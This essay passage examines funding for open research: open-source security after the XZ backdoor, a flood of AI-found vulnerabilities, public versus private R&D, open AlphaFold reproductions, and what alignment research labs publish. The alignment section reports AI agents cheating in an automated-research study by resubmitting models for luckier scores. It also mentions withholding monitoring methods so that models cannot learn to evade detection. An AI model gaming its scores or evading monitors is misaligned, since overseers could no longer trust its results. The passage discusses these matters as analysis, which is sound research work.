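The 2025 figures are from OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). OpenSSF's technical council separately awarded $663,248 to 14 of its own initiatives that year, up from $100,000 for five in 2024.

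Most of the other numbers in that report measure activity. They include more than 60 audits and other engagements, over 20,000 projects scanned and nearly 20,000 enrolments in free courses, but a scan or a course may not improve anyone's security. The 52 vulnerabilities that projects fixed are closer to an outcome, though attackers might never have found those flaws, or might have used others instead. Nobody can directly observe the result that matters, which is the number of successful attacks prevented.

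All these figures come from organisations that gave or received the money. Alpha-Omega is fairly candid about failure in its report, though, and concludes that "adding money isn't a quick fix." One of its goals for 2024 was to free the top 10,000 open-source projects of critical vulnerabilities. A contractor analysed more than 9,000 packages and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them severe. Alpha-Omega had also hoped to spread better security practices among small projects, but maintainers who already worked nights and weekends did not want more work.

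Alpha-Omega's claim to be a catalyst is harder to accept. It hopes that projects will start paying for security themselves once a grant has shown the benefit, and by 2023 the Rust and Eclipse foundations had both put security in their annual budgets. But all four ecosystems it funded in 2022 were still receiving its money for security staff in 2024. The report admits that "the path to self-funded security staffing is a long one". Software needs continual upkeep, so a grant that pays a salary may have to be renewed for as long as the job exists.

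### The XZ backdoor

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils is a good test of what this kind of funding can prevent. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained this small compression program, which most Linux systems include. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. He eventually did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that people log in to remotely.

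Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and investigating why. The damage was small, largely by luck, because most systems had not yet installed the new versions.

An audit a year or two earlier would have found no backdoor, because Jia Tan had not yet added one. Signed records of where a release came from would have been more useful. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the files people downloaded, so building every release from the public source would have left it out. But Jia Tan controlled the project and could have put that part in the public source too, though someone would have been more likely to notice it.

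XZ's real weakness was that Collin was overworked and had nobody he trusted to help. Paying a second maintainer would have addressed this, but XZ was unlikely to get a grant because Alpha-Omega prefers organisations that can hire people, and XZ was one man's spare-time project. A funder who looked at XZ in 2023 might also have chosen to pay Jia Tan, who by then seemed to be the hard-working contributor the project needed.

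The attack also shows that funding the most prominent projects leaves a large gap. An attacker needs only one neglected component, so shared software resembles what economists call a weakest-link good, whose quality depends on its worst part. Alpha-Omega has tried to reach smaller projects through Apache Airflow, a data-processing scheduler that depends on 719 other projects. Airflow's maintainers began by contacting the people behind 16 of them. Alpha-Omega reports that this personal contact worked better than automated scanning. Such contact might also help a maintainer in Collin's position, but 16 projects is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands that need attention.

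Attackers more commonly break into an honest maintainer's account. According to OpenSSF, they did this in 2025 with packages that people download billions of times a week. The funders' work on release tools looks much more useful against these attacks. With one such tool, trusted publishing, projects no longer need to store long-lived passwords in their release systems, where attackers could steal them.

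### AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

AI models became much better at finding vulnerabilities in late 2025 and 2026. Each publicly reported vulnerability gets a number, known as a CVE. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports 88,601 CVEs in 2026 by 29 October, up 125.3% on the same period in 2025. Not all of these are in open-source software, and some of the increase comes from better detection rather than worse software. But maintainers have to read and judge every report they receive, including the false ones.

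On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to help maintainers deal with these reports. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. The funding was a big increase for Alpha-Omega, which had given a little over $20 million in its first four years. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of Linux, said in the announcement that grant money alone would not solve the problem. He thought maintainers needed practical help sorting and processing the reports.

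Some of the donors sell the models that produce the reports. An AWS manager acknowledged this in the announcement, saying that the same models "creating these challenges can also solve them". AI companies depend on open-source software like everyone else, but they also have a reputation to protect if their products help criminals break into that software, a motive Google and Microsoft did not have when they founded Alpha-Omega.

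In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. The aim was for defenders to use it before attackers had anything similar. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists up to $100 million in credits for using the model, $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Airflow and many other projects.

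Anthropic's $2.5 million gift in April is probably part of the $12.5 million from March rather than an addition to it. AWS said that its share of the March money was $2.5 million. The donors amount to five companies, because Google DeepMind is part of Google and GitHub is part of Microsoft, and five equal shares would come to exactly $12.5 million. Anthropic's $1.5 million for Apache is also included in a larger figure, the $1.75 million that started an Apache programme on responsible AI. The other $250,000 came from Alpha-Omega. The Apache Software Foundation hopes to raise $10 million for the programme.

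The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their stated value, and projects can spend them only on Anthropic's models. They can help produce a patch, but they can't pay the person who has to decide whether it is safe to release. In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits for patching widely used projects, automating some of that work and trying more ambitious approaches to security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

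Maintainers' time is now the main limit on securing shared software. TNW (2026) reported that the models used in Glasswing found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month, faster than anyone could patch them. In June the chief executive of Endor Labs, a security company, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws from recent months had been fixed. His company stands to gain from concern about unpatched flaws, but maintainers' own accounts are consistent with his claim.

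### Two projects under pressure

Drupal, a system for building websites, received a six-month grant from Alpha-Omega in May 2026. Its security team does not allow engineers to approve their own fixes, so hiring a single full-time engineer would have left volunteers with a backlog of fixes to review. The Drupal Association instead divided the money among several part-time people. One writes fixes, two review them, and another protects the system that distributes the software. The two reviewers were already on the security team, and the grant partly pays for work they would otherwise have done as volunteers.

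Farriss writes in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that the team resolved 10 security issues in the first six weeks, more than the eight it had promised for the whole six months. But the target had assumed far fewer reports. According to Alpha-Omega, the initiative dealt with 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October. The team had expected to spend most of its time finding and fixing flaws. Farriss writes that the more interesting challenge was adapting the whole process to AI-generated reports, many of which were better than expected.

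Programmers who use Erlang and the related language Elixir had a similar experience. Their shared package registry, Hex, had its first comprehensive outside audit in early 2026, funded by Alpha-Omega. An auditor delivered a draft report in February, and by 3 April the Hex team had finished the last of the repairs he recorded. Later that month a programmer used AI to look for flaws in the wider ecosystem, out of curiosity, and the results soon alarmed him and his colleagues.

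The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026) reports that CVEs rose from one in January to 80 in August. An emergency grant from Alpha-Omega paid for an engineer to scan the most popular packages. About a third of the findings were vulnerabilities, a third were ordinary bugs and a third were neither. By September the foundation had scanned 100 of the top 1,000 packages and the languages themselves. It had found vulnerabilities in nearly half of these projects, leading to more than 200 CVEs.

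This casts doubt on a lesson Alpha-Omega drew in 2024, when it scanned 9,000 packages, found only 75 bugs and called open-source projects "remarkably secure". The later search produced more than 200 CVEs from about 100 packages. The two searches covered different software, and the earlier one looked only for the most common kinds of flaw, but the gap is so large that the older tools must have missed a lot. Funders who relied on them would have badly underestimated how much work was needed.

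The Erlang foundation does all this with the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff. It says the grant will last only a few months, and has asked the companies that use the languages to take over the cost.

### A shared team for repairs

Several companies may find the same flaw with the same AI model, and each may send the maintainer its own report and patch. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation and a group of companies launched Akrites to prevent this. Its single team checks findings, works with maintainers on a fix and decides when to tell the public. If a critical package has no active maintainer, the team will look after it as a last resort. Alpha-Omega provided the initial funding, and the founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised engineers and money.

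Akrites keeps its findings confidential until a fix is ready. Nightly release suited the Human Genome Project, but publishing an unpatched vulnerability would help attackers. The repaired software is open to everyone, but members may learn about dangers to their own systems before other users do. This would give companies a reason to join, which the publicly available fix can't, but it would also leave smaller users exposed for longer.

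### Small sums for valuable software

The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that writing all widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion. They also estimated that companies would have to spend about $8.8 trillion if each had to create for itself the open-source software it relies on, but that figure counts the same software again for every company. The lower figure is therefore a fairer comparison for spending on shared software. Alpha-Omega's annual budget, which Alpha-Omega puts at over $7 million, is around 0.2% of it, and $12.5 million is about 0.3%.

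How much the companies should spend depends on how much harm another dollar of security work would prevent, which neither figure measures. The value of the software only sets a rough upper limit. Still, 0.2% of the replacement cost seems unlikely to be enough when a foundation that supports two programming languages has 1.3 people to handle 80 vulnerabilities a month. These totals leave out what companies pay their own employees to work on open-source projects.

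Voluntary giving has not closed the funding gap. Companies that join the Open Source Pledge promise to pay maintainers. Two years after the pledge began, its 37 members had paid about $8.4 million in total, according to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* by Sentry, a software company that helped start the pledge. Sentry gave $1 million in 2026. Thousands of other companies use the same software but have not joined.

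OpenSSF's board has begun to favour charging the heaviest users of package registries. These registries serve trillions of downloads a year, often with two or three staff and donated computing. ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* reports that GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype are among the companies that signed a pledge supporting new ways to fund them. Under the proposal, individual developers and small organisations would still use the registries for free, while large companies would pay for services such as faster access, technical support and detailed security records.

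This brings back a small amount of exclusion, much as ProCD charged businesses more than the public. The software would remain open, and the registry would have an income that didn't depend on a recent disaster or a donor's goodwill. But the plan doesn't yet commit any registry to a price. Most maintainers also have no registry through which to charge anyone, so a project like XZ would still depend on somebody deciding to pay for it.

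## When public research displaces private research and when it feeds it

Funders of shared software rarely have a private competitor they could displace, but anyone who funds an open version of something a company hopes to sell has one.

An open substitute takes customers from a private result when it works about as well, customers can use it without the company's help, and it arrives while the private version still has years of sales ahead. An open complement raises private investment only if companies have scientists who can use it and some way to stop rivals from copying what they build on it. Cook-Deegan notes that drug companies expanded their own biology research in the 1980s partly to make faster use of public science, and that the companies best at this tended to do well.

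Public research can also displace private research without competing for any customers, if it hires scientists whom companies would otherwise have employed.

### When a company would still invest

Suppose a company must spend 300 to build a database and can then earn 100 a year until a free version appears. Ignoring interest, its profit after $T$ years of sales is $100T - 300$, so it needs more than three years of sales to make money.

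| What the company expects | Cost | Income | Profit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free version after five years of sales | 300 | 500 | 200 | Invests |
| A free version after two years of sales | 300 | 200 | −100 | Stays out |
| The same two years, but open data save it 150 | 150 | 200 | 50 | Invests |
| The same saving, but a rival also uses the open data and takes half the sales | 150 | 100 | −50 | Stays out |

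Celera expected a long enough head start to fall in the top row of the table. It also cut its costs by using the public project's data, as in the third row.

The last row matters because everyone can get open data at little cost. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found that companies' average returns from using public science are small, especially in crowded technical fields. The first company to use a piece of science earns higher returns, partly because it can get broader patents than later users.

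The company's decision also depends on when it hears about the open project and whether it believes the promised date. If it thinks two years and five years of sales are equally likely, it expects 350 in revenue and invests. Suppose instead that it has already spent 200 when a funder announces a free version that will limit it to two years of sales. It will still finish the database, because spending another 100 brings in 200, but it will lose 100 overall and may be less willing to start the next project.

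Deterring the company isn't always harmful. If it stays out, its customers lose two years of access to a paid version, but nobody spends 300 duplicating the database. The loss is serious only if early access is worth a lot, as it was to the drug companies that subscribed to Celera.

### What NIH grants did to private patents

Crowding out is hard to measure because public funders and companies are attracted to the same promising subjects, so both may increase their spending at once even if neither influences the other. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using a quirk in how NIH awards grants.

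Committees of scientists, each covering one field such as cell signalling, first score the applications. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a disease or part of the body, then ranks its applications by how well they placed within their committees. It funds them in that order until the money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below it, so a research area with six applications near the cut-off should get about three grants. If it gets four, the extra grant is a windfall that is mostly luck. The economists calculated these windfalls from the 25 applications on each side of the cut-off. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the next, as you would expect if the windfalls were luck.

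Azoulay and colleagues used data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and more than 232,000 private patents in the life sciences. About 39% of these patents cited NIH-funded research, but companies might have paid for the same research themselves if NIH had not. The researchers therefore counted every private patent that drew on similar research, whoever had funded it. If NIH funding had merely replaced private money, it would not have changed that total.

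An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents, or one for every two to three grants. Over half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

The estimate of 2.7 patents is imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with anything from roughly zero to five patents. A simpler comparison that doesn't rely on windfalls gives 3.6 patents with less uncertainty, but it is more easily biased, because promising subjects attract both public and private research. The two estimates make it unlikely that NIH money completely displaced private research.

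Some displacement could still have happened. Azoulay and colleagues point out that patents can increase even if companies spend less, for example because scientists trained with NIH money join them, or because public results help them choose better projects. Most NIH money also goes to basic research, which companies use but rarely sell. The study is therefore good evidence that open inputs feed private research in medicine, but much weaker evidence that a company will be unharmed when a publicly funded project gives away the product it sells.

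### What universities did to corporate research

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*. They studied 3,372 listed American companies between 1980 and 2015, and separated three things universities produce: published papers, PhD graduates and patented inventions.

The economists also needed changes in public research that had nothing to do with how promising a technology was. They used the party balance on the congressional subcommittees that set federal agencies' budgets, which helps predict how much each agency spends on research. They then worked out each company's exposure to each agency's budget from the company's earlier papers and patents.

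The table shows their estimates for an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something varies.

| What increased | Company patents | Company papers | Leading scientists employed | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% | −38% |
| PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% | +33% |
| University papers | no clear effect | no clear effect | very small increase | no clear effect |

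The first row describes what happens when the relevant university patents almost triple, because one standard deviation is nearly twice the average. Arora and colleagues calculated the 51% fall in company patents by extending the slope at the average in a straight line, but their equation is in logarithms. Applying the equation to the whole increase gives a fall of about 25%. The same correction reduces the effect of graduates on patents from 53% to about 38%. A 10% rise in university patents, a more realistic change, would reduce company patents by about 2.5%.

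University patents also reduced companies' profits. If companies had mainly licensed university inventions instead of developing their own, their profits should have risen. The economists conclude that the inventions mostly compete with established companies, perhaps through startups.

The negative effect depends heavily on the method. In a simple comparison, companies exposed to more university patents had slightly more patents themselves, and the effect becomes negative only after the adjustment for politics. The adjustments for papers, graduates and patents all come from the same agency budgets, so separating their effects relies on fairly subtle differences between companies. The direction of the result is plausible, but I would not use its size to set a budget.

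University patents aren't open results, either, because a university can license one exclusively to a startup. An established company may then face a competitor whose invention it can't copy. An open alternative is like a paper in that anyone may use it, but it is also like a patented invention if it is finished enough to replace what a company makes for itself. The study doesn't include anything with both properties, so neither row of the table applies directly to open alternatives.

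### Why the findings differ

The findings probably differ mainly because the studies cover different industries. Azoulay and colleagues studied only the life sciences, where Arora and colleagues also found some benefit from public knowledge. The later journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, emphasises this more. It reports little immediate response to university papers on average, but a stronger one in the life sciences and among companies close to the technological frontier.

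The studies also count different companies. Azoulay and colleagues included private patents from companies of any size, so a startup's patent could make up for one that an established company abandoned. Arora and colleagues counted only listed American companies, so the same events would appear as a loss in their data. This can't fully explain why the results differ, because Azoulay and colleagues found that companies with more than 500 employees also patented more after NIH windfalls. Both studies probably miss some benefits in other countries. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about half of the productivity gains from American public research outside defence go to other countries, partly through openly accessible science.

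Newer European research mostly finds that public research funding increases private research spending. France spent several billion euros on groups of academic laboratories, and *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect on nearby companies that worked on similar science. Each extra euro of academic funding led to another €0.81 of private research spending. An earlier version (Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) attributes this mainly to companies paying public laboratories for research, and to a lesser extent to informal contacts and scientists changing jobs.

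Although the overall effect is positive, this supports one of Arora and colleagues' conclusions, because companies in both studies gained more from people than from published papers alone. A funder who posts a dataset but employs nobody to help others use it might therefore get much less private research in return.

*The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) uses changes in defence spending, which depend more on politics than on an industry's prospects, to estimate that a 10% increase in government-funded research for an industry or company leads to 5–6% more privately funded research. But a government contract that pays for a company's own research is very different from a free result that all its rivals can use. *Public research and development money unlocks lasting economic growth* (University of Southampton, 2026) reports that, across the American economy,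 each extra dollar of public research generates $2.60 to $4.30 of output after a year, partly by stimulating private investment, but this is also little help to a funder deciding whether to make the results open.

Whether public research displaces private research may also depend on the time horizon. *Public R&D, private R&D and growth* (Huang, Lai and Peretto, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that the two can move in opposite directions in the short run and together in the long run. A study covering only a few years could therefore find crowding out that later reverses.

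### AlphaFold and its open reproductions

The AI system AlphaFold came from private research that would have been impossible without public data. DeepMind trained the version that made it famous on about 170,000 protein structures from the public Protein Data Bank. At the Structural Genomics Consortium's early cost of roughly $200,000 per structure, these would have cost $34 billion. That estimate is crude, but no AI company would have paid anything close to it.

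DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and later released predictions for about 200 million proteins. It shared less of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The journal *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. Researchers could make a limited number of predictions a day on a website, but not for commercial purposes. After more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024, but gave the model's trained parameters only to academics who applied for them, and still banned commercial use.

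By then, other groups had rebuilt much of it. The paper described the method in detail and most of the training data were public, so those groups mainly needed skilled people and computing power.

Chai Discovery, a startup whose investors included OpenAI, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. The company reported a 77% success rate on a standard test of placing small molecules in proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November, an MIT team with public and charitable funding, including a US National Science Foundation grant, released Boltz-1. The team reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's and released the code, the parameters and the means of retraining the model, all free for commercial use. The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance also built their own versions.

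OpenFold3, from a nonprofit consortium that includes companies, took longer. The consortium released a preview in October 2025, 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, and the developers said the model did not yet match AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule.

Most of these comparisons come from the models' developers. Independent researchers have since found that AlphaFold 3 and the reproductions that came close to matching it all do much worse when a drug binds in a way unlike anything in their training data.

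The reproductions replaced AlphaFold 3 for companies that weren't allowed to use it, but they did not end private research. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, raised $600 million in March 2025, when several reproductions were already available. In February 2026 it described a new proprietary system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases. It published results but not the method, so outsiders cannot properly check the claim or rebuild the system. Chai Discovery also has not released its next model, which designs antibodies.

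Open work also continued. In June 2025 the MIT team, with computing help from the drug company Recursion, released Boltz-2, which also estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. A group of drug companies has started training OpenFold3 further on their unpublished structures and is keeping the improved model for themselves. Private research now builds on the open model, as it did earlier on the Protein Data Bank.

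Fast copying may also have encouraged secrecy, though nobody has shown that it did. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied 800,000 corporate papers and found that companies produce more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. Isomorphic's decision not to publish its method would be another response to rivals using a company's research.

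### Whose effort counts

Whether a second version is wasteful also depends on how separate efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three kinds of public good. Usually efforts add up, as when donors contribute to a fund. Sometimes only the best effort counts, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and one hit is enough to save the city. With weakest-link goods, only the weakest effort counts, as when each resident of a low island builds a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

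Suppose three contributors make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and a funder can add 3 to one of them. If the result is the sum of the efforts, it rises from 16 to 19 whoever gets the money. If only the largest effort counts, the funder must back the contributor at 9, which raises the result to 12. If only the smallest counts, it must back the contributor at 2, which raises the result to 5.

Even when users want only the best tool, a second-best open version is useful if they aren't allowed to use the best one. AlphaFold 3 may have been slightly better than Boltz-1, but drug companies couldn't use it, so Boltz-1 only had to be better than the models they could use.

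Real cases fit these categories loosely. Each public centre's work on the genome added to the total, but between the finished public genome and Celera's, only the better one mattered to most users. Software security doesn't depend only on the weakest component either, because a flaw in a popular program does more harm than one in a program few people use.

| Case | Which effort counts | Relation to private research | Main funders | Outcome |
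|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | The best, once a whole genome exists | Substitute for Celera's data, input for drug companies | US government, Wellcome | Celera stopped selling sequence |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | All of them, since each protein adds something | Mostly a complement, though it also replaced some companies' work on structures | Drug companies, governments, charities | Over 4,000 structures and about 200 probes, and companies tested their own drugs |
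| OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega | Mostly the weakest | Upkeep of software that companies already use | Large technology companies | Better security in funded projects, but many others neglected |
| Protein Data Bank | All of them | Input for AlphaFold | Mostly public funders | Made AlphaFold possible |
| Open versions of AlphaFold 3 | The best that users are allowed to have | Substitute for AlphaFold 3, input for later models | Investors, companies, public and charitable grants | Close to AlphaFold 3 within four to six months, but proprietary successors moved ahead |

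AlphaFold 3 is the only private result in the table that was finished before serious work on its open substitutes began. A company that publishes a method like this, using mostly public data, must now expect a free copy in about half a year. In the invented example, half a year of sales would bring in 50 against a cost of 300. Such a company can invest only if it hides the method or earns money from something else. Isomorphic, which wants to sell drugs, is doing both.

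## Which alignment research is private and who funds open versions

Frontier labs sell the use of their models. Like Isomorphic, they don't need to sell their research, so they can publish a lot of their alignment work. But some alignment research also makes models reliable enough to sell, and the labs keep much of that private.

Alignment research includes methods for training models, the data and reward models those methods need, evaluations and audits, and tools for examining a model's internals. A reward model is a second AI model that scores answers during training, usually after learning which answers people prefer.

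### What the labs publish and withhold

All three labs publish ideas for training methods, but none publishes the full recipe for a flagship model, including how much of each kind of training it gets and in what order. OpenAI described learning from human feedback in 2022 and deliberative alignment in 2024, in which a model learns the text of its safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic has published constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers. It has also published the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. Google DeepMind researchers published consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains flattery or a jailbreak (wording designed to get around its safety training).

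Data and reward models are the most private part of alignment research. Anthropic released about 170,000 human comparisons of answers in 2022, and OpenAI released 800,000 labels on steps in maths solutions in 2023. Both sets are old, and the labs have not released the equivalents for their current flagship models. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, but without their training data. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* therefore overstates the secrecy when it says that OpenAI and Anthropic neither release models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them.

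The labs are more open about evaluations. They publish long reports, often called system cards, on how new models behaved in tests. Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test whether another misbehaves in difficult simulated situations, and Google DeepMind released code for some of its tests of dangerous capabilities. But the labs withhold many test questions and most of the transcripts. Outsiders can run Petri on released models but can't check a lab's results on unreleased versions.

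Google DeepMind has probably done the most to help outsiders study a model's internals. It released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. Anthropic released software for tracing how open-weight models reach an answer, and OpenAI released autoencoders for GPT-2, a model from 2019. These tools require a model's weights (its trained parameters), so outsiders can't use them on the labs' flagship models.

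### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An Anthropic paper is a good example of how much a lab will publish and where it stops. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested in August 2026 whether AI agents could find training methods that fix known alignment failures. They later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result better.

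They chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and a small open-weight model to fix for each. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the failure.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it.
3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
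4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks.
5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

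A method that raised a model from 60% to 90% would therefore close three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Closing 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

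The best methods worked for all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the Petri audits.

The comparison with human researchers is much weaker. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues report that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans couldn't see their scores and revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

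An outsider could repeat most of this. The code and benchmarks are public, and anyone can download the small models. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960 per failure. 150 training runs would need about 75 GPU-hours, plus scoring. A university group could afford that, although it would have to pay Anthropic for Claude or use a different model.

Outsiders can't reproduce the most commercially relevant experiment. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Outsiders don't have the early version or a full description of the training that led to the 72%. They also can't check how much of the 65% came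 from choosing the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audit.

The study covers only failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A lab would then be confident in a model it had failed to align. Chen and colleagues' monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The low rate is reassuring about crude cheating but is little evidence about honest mistakes.

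Anthropic has published code for similar projects. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released an agent in *A3* that repairs safety failures with little human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues released agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that look for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. All three projects came at least partly from the Anthropic Fellows Program.

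### Profit, safety and things nobody wrote up

Labs seldom explain a particular omission, but they have sometimes given general reasons. OpenAI cited competition and safety for leaving the training method, the data and the size of the model out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. When it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, it again gave competitive advantage as one reason. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

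Companies that release weights also keep some things private. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen team did not release the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model, and suggests competition as the likely reason. A base model is a model before post-training, and rivals could have built products on it.

Safety is a better reason for withholding a working jailbreak or test questions about biological weapons. It can also justify hiding how a lab monitors its models, because a future model might learn from a published description how to avoid detection. Akrites also keeps software flaws confidential, but only until there is a fix, whereas a monitoring method may need protection for as long as the lab uses it.

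Some research stays private only because nobody wrote it up. A clear example comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that tries to release everything about its Olmo models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun the post-training of OLMo 2. Ai2 had not published the settings it logged for its reinforcement learning runs or the exact version of the code. Its experiment names gave learning rates of 7×10⁻⁷ and 9×10⁻⁷, but its published commands used 5×10⁻⁷. Ai2 has no obvious reason to hide these details, so leaving them out was probably an oversight. Labs that aren't trying to be open must have far more undocumented work, especially on methods that failed.

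A funder can pay researchers to write up that sort of work, and the lab may welcome the help. The lab would be less happy for a funder to pay for a write-up of a training method that gives it an edge over its competitors.

### The open post-training recipe

Several groups now release complete recipes for training their models. In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. CNA reports that the release includes the training data, code, methods and intermediate versions. Ai2's newest recipe is narrower. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, presents a small agent that learned to do research entirely in simulated search environments.

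Ai2's Olmo 3, from November 2025, is the best general recipe to examine because outsiders have already rerun much of its post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, describes two main versions built from the same base model. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly. The table gives the amounts of data for the 7-billion-parameter models, as listed in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

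| Stage | What the model does | Data for Think | Data for Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Imitates example answers | About 2.3 million worked solutions | About 2.2 million examples, some of them using software tools |
| 2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Learns to favour the better of two answers | About 200,000 pairs | About 260,000 pairs |
| 3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well | Maths, code, instructions and chat | A separate set of similar tasks |

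Instruct starts from the version of Think that has finished the first stage. In the second stage, many pairs of answers contain one from a strong model and one from a much weaker model. Making pairs this way is cheaper than asking people to compare answers. In the third stage, a program can often score the answers, for example by running the model's code to see whether it works.

The recipe is open, but it relies partly on private research. The worked solutions for Think came from two open-weight Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and some of the examples for Instruct came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This is the reverse of the genome case, where Celera built its private genome partly from public data.

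Post-training takes a small part of the computing. The *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, a third-party digest and therefore a weak source, says the 32-billion-parameter Think model was trained for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, with nine of those days spent on post-training. At the digest's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run cost about $2.75 million and the post-training about $440,000. Data Phoenix's *Ai2's Olmo 3.1* reports that Ai2 released an improved version, Olmo 3.1, in December 2025 after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs. That adds about $225,000 at the same price. These sums leave out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of making the data, which may well be larger. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip company NVIDIA awarded it $152 million for open AI infrastructure.

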